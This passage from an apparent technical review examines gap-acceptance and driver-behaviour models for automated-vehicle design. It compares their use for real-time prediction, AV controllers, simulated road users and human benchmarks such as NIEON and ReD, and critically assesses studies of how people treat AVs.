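Prior information about the population reduces the data needed from each person. Bachmann and van Maanen (2024), in *Towards the application of evidence accumulation models*, used simulations and a reanalysis of experimental data to show that, with such information, about 20 observations per person are enough to estimate most parameters adequately. The simulator studies easily exceed that number, but the drivers in the naturalistic study by Li and colleagues met only about 8 gaps each. The prior information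 has to come from similar people, because a prior based on drivers in their twenties would pull a 70-year-old's estimates towards theirs.

Traffic researchers have hardly used hierarchical analysis. The review includes only one example, from a 2024 pedestrian study by Theisen, Schießl and colleagues, and it reproduced the patterns from the pooled fits. That is mildly reassuring about pooling, although the analysis doesn't test for age effects.

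According to Bontje and colleagues, Ma and colleagues fitted pedestrian models to each person separately in 2025 and 2026. The 2026 study also added a personal factor, cognitive load, and the model worked best when load weakened the pedestrian's response to the evidence. Measurements of brain activity supported this. Load is easier to study than age because experimenters can vary it within the same person.

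Software is becoming less of an obstacle. *HSSM*, by Fengler, Xu and colleagues, presents a Python toolbox for hierarchical models of this kind, in which a parameter can be a regression on other variables. Those variables can change from one decision to the next, but models of gap acceptance also need a drift that changes within a decision.

The larger obstacle is recruiting enough older drivers. The standard sample-size formula gives about 30 drivers in each age group for an 80% chance of detecting a boundary difference of 0.73 standard deviations, even if the experiment measures every driver's boundary perfectly.

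## Which criteria matter for which use in automated-vehicle design

Which criteria matter depends on what the model is for. Gap-acceptance models have four main uses in AV design: predicting people's actions in real time, choosing the AV's own movement, simulating road users for tests, and setting a human benchmark. For example, a developer who simulates a town's traffic needs a model that includes age, because some of the simulated drivers should be old. Such a model is of little help to an AV approaching a junction, because the AV usually can't tell how old the waiting driver is.

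### Predicting a person in real time

Suppose an AV is passing a side road where a driver is waiting, and failing to predict that she will pull out is fifty times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily. The AV should slow down whenever her chance of pulling out is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. The model's small probabilities therefore have to be accurate, and these are the probabilities that a few unusual drivers will accept gaps that nearly everyone refuses.

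Small probabilities are hard to check. If drivers reject all of 300 similar gaps, the true chance of acceptance could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). On the benchmark's critical splits, no model's predictions at the last safe moment were much better than guessing. An engineer needs held-out tests on new drivers and roads, with far more examples of rare acceptances than the benchmark contains.

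Dynamic updating is essential because both vehicles may change speed. Response time matters less. A rough prediction of when the driver will enter the AV's lane is often enough, because the AV can keep tracking the other vehicle and rerun the model.

An AV can get road geometry from its map, and it can use what a driver is doing in place of age or driving style. Peng, Zhu and Lenneman (2022), in *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, used a public traffic camera in Jackson, Wyoming, to record more than 5,000 gaps that left-turning drivers accepted or rejected. Drivers who crept forward at the line accepted shorter gaps than drivers who stopped fully. Distance alone predicted 89.8% of these decisions correctly and time alone 83.3%, but the two did equally well at roundabouts. Peng and colleagues suggest that speed is easier to judge when a car crosses the field of view than when it approaches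 head-on. An AV's model may therefore need different weights for distance and time at the two kinds of junction.

The prediction also has to be ready within about a tenth of a second for every road user nearby. Logistic regression is easily fast enough. A drift-diffusion model that simulates 1,000 decisions of 3 seconds each, in steps of 0.1 seconds, needs 30,000 steps, which a modern processor can run in about a millisecond. The Commotions model was too slow for prediction until Schumann and colleagues made it about 10,000 times faster.

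### Choosing the AV's own movement

An AV that can influence a driver needs to predict how she would respond to each manoeuvre it could make. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes controllers that do this, score each predicted outcome for safety and comfort, and pick the best manoeuvre. A controller that considers 20 manoeuvres needs 20 predictions where a plain forecast needs one, so computing time is more limited here than for any other use.

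A model can forecast well and still be wrong about the effect of the AV's own action. Take 100 invented encounters between an approaching car and a driver waiting to turn left:

| | Driver turns | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching car brakes | 36 | 4 |
| Approaching car holds its speed | 4 | 56 |

Drivers turned in 90% of the encounters in which the car braked and in 7% of the others, so a classifier trained on these data would predict that drivers turn when the car brakes. But perhaps the cars braked because the drivers had already started to turn, and no driver responded to the braking. In that case, if an AV relied on this classifier and braked to let drivers go, many of them would stay where they were.

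Using only the braking that came before the waiting driver moved would help, though the approaching driver may have braked because the waiting driver looked ready to go. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides when the car brakes. The nudging study controlled the braking in this way and also predicted manoeuvres left out of the fitting, which makes it the most relevant test so far for this use.

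Response time is essential here. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to decide and the AV brakes for only one second, the AV may speed up again just as the driver sets off.

Developers don't always check the driver model inside a controller. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) replicated a driver model that had learned its reward function from human driving. They first checked whether it chose the right manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or staying behind, and then whether it carried out the manoeuvre as people do. It chose the right manoeuvre in only 40% of its predictions.

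### Do models fitted to human-driven traffic carry over to AVs?

Nearly all the data behind gap-acceptance models come from people facing human-driven cars or simulated cars. If people treat AVs differently, the models may be wrong for every use in which someone has to respond to an AV.

The largest comparison on real roads is the May 2026 study of Waymo cars by Alhuraish and colleagues, in which the median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the AV and 9.57 metres ahead of HDVs. The full distribution is more informative than the medians:

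| Gap on entry | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of HDVs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5–10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Gaps under 5 metres and gaps over 10 metres are both less common ahead of the AV. If drivers simply accepted 2 metres less from an AV, gaps under 5 metres would be more common. We would expect both differences if the AV keeps a steady distance from the car in front and so offers a narrower range of gaps. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the AV's following policy may affect the result.

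Speed is another confound. The median cut-in speed was 52 km/h ahead of the AV and 38 km/h ahead of HDVs. Among cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gaps still differed, at 7.51 metres for the AV and 9.25 metres for HDVs. But this comparison doesn't control for traffic density, and some of the HDVs were up to 75 metres from the AV, possibly in different traffic.

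The distances are also a poor measure of risk. In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of the AV, the gap was not closing when the driver entered it. A driver who merges 7 metres ahead of a slower car is pulling away from it and may need no more room. Alhuraish and colleagues could calculate the time to collision in only 61 of the AV cases, and it did not differ significantly from that for HDVs. Although a faster car in front makes the gap grow, they interpret the higher relative speed of drivers cutting in ahead of the AV as a sign that the drivers expected it to give way.

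The reported figures are also inconsistent. In the results table, the merging driver is typically about 7 km/h faster than the AV, but at one point in the text the AV is described as at least as fast. The median minimum distance during the manoeuvre, 12.1 metres, is larger than the median gap on entry, although a manoeuvre's minimum distance can't exceed its gap on entry. The recommendation that AVs add a buffer of at least 2 metres seems premature.

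*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) measured critical gaps more directly. Eighteen men sat in their own cars beside a quiet Dutch road while a Toyota Prius approached at 40 km/h. Each man lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have merged in front of it. The same professional driver drove the Prius in every run, but in some runs it had a fake sensor on the roof and a "self-driving" sticker, and he kept his hands low on the wheel. The critical gap was significantly smaller when the car looked automated.

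Before the last three "automated" runs, the men read either that the AV drove very safely or that it could miss things around it:

| Information | Critical gap before | Critical gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8.8 s | 7.6 s |
| Negative | 6.7 s | 6.5 s |

Only the drop after positive information was significant. The men in that group also started with longer gaps, so they had more room to shorten them.

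Such information doesn't fully explain the smaller gaps, since Soni and colleagues also report a smaller critical gap in the "automated" runs before anyone had read the information. However, the test statistic for that comparison is too large for 18 pairs, so they probably counted repeated runs by the same man as independent. The men also knew which car was meant to be automated, and they responded with a hand gesture, which carries no risk.

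Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, let people in a simulator choose to merge ahead of either human-driven or automated cars. Under time pressure, participants accepted significantly more gaps ahead of the automated cars. Offering both kinds of car may have drawn their attention to the difference.

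The opposing evidence includes the overtaking experiment, which found no overall difference when the same software drove both kinds of car, and the three earlier studies that Mohammad and colleagues cite. Soni and colleagues mention a simulator study by Fuest and colleagues (2020) in which marking the AV also made no difference. Soni and colleagues' own field test found no overall difference in following distance, but half the men followed the "AV" more closely than the HDV and half kept further back. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* describes a similar split in a simulator, where more than 90% of participants changed their behaviour among AVs, but in different ways. An average difference near zero can therefore hide real changes in individuals.

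An AV's driving style probably also affects which gaps people accept. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections in Mixed-Human Driven and Automated-Vehicle Traffic*, found that drivers had larger critical gaps ahead of recognisable AVs that drove aggressively than ahead of defensive ones. So a model fitted to people facing one company's AVs may not suit another company's, or the same company's after a software update.

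Engineers can reasonably start with a model fitted to HDV data and correct it with AV data. If people only become bolder or more cautious overall around AVs, it may be enough to re-estimate the constant in a logistic model or the starting bias in a drift-diffusion model, which needs fewer observations than a complete refit. If people learn that an AV that slows down always gives way, the effect of braking on their decisions also changes and has to be re-estimated.

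### Simulating road users for tests

A developer can replay recorded traffic around a simulated AV, but the recorded drivers won't react to it. If the AV brakes earlier than the original car did, a driver who waited in the recording will still wait. Scarì and colleagues point out that such replays can't show how well an AV interacts with people. Simulated drivers need to keep updating their decisions in response to what the AV does.

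Realistic response times are essential too. Simulated drivers who respond instantly would brake in time for almost any mistake the AV made, and the AV would seem safer than it is. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) also calls for models that represent how drivers take in and understand a situation, so that simulated drivers can make human errors.

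Driver traits matter most in simulation. If critical gaps are normally distributed with a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, about 1 driver in 44 has a critical gap under 3 seconds. A simulation that gives every driver the average critical gap may never include that driver. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) describes a European project, BERTHA, whose driver models aim to represent this diversity. A model can get the range of drivers right even if its individual predictions are wrong, so a test of the model should compare distributions. Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating behavioral adaptation of human drivers in predicting traffic efficiency of mixed traffic*, studied how drivers' adaptation to AVs affects traffic at T-junctions, which matters for simulations of a future with many AVs.

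Developers often generate unusual gaps deliberately because they seldom occur. To estimate the AV's real crash rate from these simulations, developers need to know how common such gaps are on real roads. Suppose 1 simulated driver in 10 cuts in at under 3 metres, compared with 1 in 1,000 on the road. Each crash that follows such a cut-in should count as a hundredth of a crash in the estimate. If the true road figure is 1 in 200, the weight should be five times as large.

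Models trained on ordinary recordings may also fail to produce dangerous cases. A driving world model generates possible futures from camera footage. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), two existing world models generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of futures that started half a second before a real one. The paper's own model did so in 86% of such futures, and in 8% of futures that started from similar but uneventful footage. The 8% matters as much as the 86%, because a simulator that generates false crashes would penalise an AV for driving safely.

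Computing time matters less in simulated tests because the model does not have to respond in real time. The traffic generator in *CrashDiffuser* (2026) takes about 10 to 15 seconds to plan each second of a vehicle's movement on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. That would be too slow for a moving AV but is acceptable for a few hundred test scenarios. A developer simulating millions of encounters would still want something faster.

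### Setting a human benchmark

A human benchmark is a model of how a good driver would have handled a situation, for comparison with what an AV did. The main published benchmarks are models of collision avoidance, which predict how an approaching driver reacts after someone cuts in or pulls out. A gap-acceptance model instead predicts whether that person will cut in or pull out at all.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. They removed the driver's braking from the recording and let each model brake instead:

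| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Median timing compared with the driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

With no reaction at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

The threshold model waits at least 1.15 seconds to brake after the other car reaches 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. In that time, a car moving sideways at 1 m/s covers 1.15 metres, and one moving at 2 m/s covers 2.3 metres. Olleja and colleagues found that all three crashes involved cars that moved across quickly. The fuzzy model can brake too early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and it may react to small movements that a careful driver would ignore. A regulator who relied on it might wrongly conclude that a human could have prevented a crash.

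Both are algorithmic models that a regulator can read line by line, but this interpretability didn't guarantee human-like behaviour. An earlier study had tested them only on everyday driving. The humans' perfect record partly reflects the choice to study near-crashes, but only three of the 685 events Olleja and colleagues started with were crashes.

Engström, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, offer an alternative to a fixed delay. Their clock starts when another road user first does something surprising, and the response time depends on how long the surprising evidence takes to build up:

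response time = intercept + slope × build-up time

Suppose the intercept is 0.5 seconds and the slope is 0.8. A driver then responds after about 0.7 seconds if the evidence builds up in 0.3 seconds, and after 2.1 seconds if it takes 2 seconds. A fixed delay of 1.5 seconds would be too slow in the first case and too fast in the second. Engström and colleagues also present this relationship as evidence accumulation, but Bontje and colleagues note that Engström's team fitted the accumulator only to response times generated by the regression.

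Waymo uses this approach in its NIEON model, which represents a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo (2022) acknowledges that no real driver performs at that level. Lowering the intercept makes the benchmark stricter, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, simulated conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes. In the 16 conflicts that the Waymo software entered, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%. A company that chooses the benchmark for its own cars has an interest in the result, so outsiders need to be able to inspect the model and its settings.

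*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) models both the manoeuvre and its timing. The simulated driver predicts several possible futures, and in most of them other road users obey the rules. It keeps to its plan while events match its expectations and preferences. When they don't, surprise accumulates, and once it reaches a threshold the driver looks for a new plan. In one simulation, the driver takes 1.4 seconds to respond when the car ahead brakes: 0.6 to perceive the braking, 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to move its foot.

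The model was tuned by hand on two kinds of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that drifts across. It was then tested on a third, in which a car turned right into the driver's path at a junction, and it largely matched people's responses without retuning. It was less accurate about steering. When an oncoming car drifted only partly into the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

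In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that it uses a model from this research, ReD (Reference Driver), to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. NIEON mainly models when a driver reacts, while ReD also models whether the driver brakes or swerves and can simulate slowing down before a conflict develops. ReD runs without human annotation, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios. The research code is available for non-commercial use.

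Waymo describes ReD as careful and competent, but the published model is designed to behave like the ordinary people in the experiments. When an oncoming car headed straight for them, most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of simulations. This similarity makes the model realistic, but a regulator may want a benchmark that performs better than most people. Someone has to choose that standard, because fitting a model to human data can't determine it.

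A benchmark for gap acceptance would test whether an AV waits too long or pulls out too soon. Peng and colleagues propose their recordings as a basis for one, partly because people in Phoenix and San Francisco had complained that AVs took too long to turn left. A logistic curve of human choices at the same type of junction would be enough to assess which gaps an AV accepts, without response times or dynamic updating, and a regulator could read it. But matching typical drivers isn't enough for safety, since some of the gaps people accept are dangerous.

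### Four uses against the criteria

"Essential" means a model without the property is likely to mislead the developer or regulator, and "useful" means the property would improve the results. The benchmark column refers to collision avoidance.

| Criterion | Predicting a person | Choosing the AV's movement | Simulating road users | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic updating | essential | essential | essential | essential |
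| Response time | useful | essential | essential | essential |
| Driver age, gender and style | minor | minor | essential | minor (the standard defines the driver) |
| Road geometry | essential | essential | essential | useful |
| Unusual gaps or conflicts | essential | useful | essential, at realistic rates | essential |
| Held-out tests | new drivers and roads | new AV manoeuvres | new drivers, roads and AV behaviour | new crashes and near-crashes |
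| Computing time | strict limit | strictest limit | looser limit | looser limit |
| Interpretability | useful | useful | useful | essential |
| Effect of the AV's own action | useful | essential | essential | minor |
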